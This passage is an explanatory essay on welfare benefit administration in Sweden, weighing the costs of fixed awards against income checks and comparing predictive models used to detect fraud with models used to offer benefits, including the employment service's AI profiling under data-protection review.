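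Changing how a benefit works involves harder choices. Suppose an agency fixes awards for six months instead of adjusting them whenever income rises. If 200 of 1,000 claimants have a rise in income that would have cut their benefit by €50 a month for the last three months, the fixed award costs an extra €30,000. Checking all 1,000 claimants once, for 90 minutes each at €40 an hour, would cost €60,000, and some could still be charged debts they don't owe. With larger rises in income, the fixed award could cost more than the checks. Claimants whose income falls would also need a way to ask for more.

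An agency can also prevent errors without waiting for parliament, which is much better for the claimant than having a careful official find them a year later. Försäkringskassan's *Handlingsplan* (2026) describes a service that transfers a child's medical certificate directly from the care provider, and a redesigned form that reduced the number of people who reported income from both a job and a business. The agency had often found that the job or the business had already ended. It warns that the drop may be partly seasonal.

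Restricting software to approvals works well if the restriction also covers checks after payment. Sweden has automated its sick-child benefit since 2005. Software pays applications that meet the rules and sends the rest to a caseworker with the reason each one failed, so the caseworker has a specific problem to resolve. But the agency later applied the fraud model to the same benefit, so a claim that software could approve might still be investigated because of a score.

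The same kind of prediction does far less harm when an agency uses it to offer a benefit than when it uses it to look for fraud. Suppose a model identifies 10,000 people who may be missing out on a benefit, and 70% of them do not qualify. The agency sends 7,000 needless letters and reaches 3,000 people who are entitled to money. With the same error rate, a fraud model could put 7,000 honest people under suspicion. A letter offering a benefit should still say that the recipient might not qualify, and the agency needs a lawful basis for using the data.

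Offering help is riskier when there isn't enough for everyone. Sweden's employment service uses AI to assess which jobseekers should get support through a programme called Rusta och matcha. In November 2026, Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reported that the data protection authority would examine whether this is lawful and whether jobseekers have been told about it. In such a system, a low score can mean that someone doesn't get a place. An agency that uses a model to find people who are missing out on help should therefore let anyone else apply on the same terms, and have an official decide those applications without using the score.
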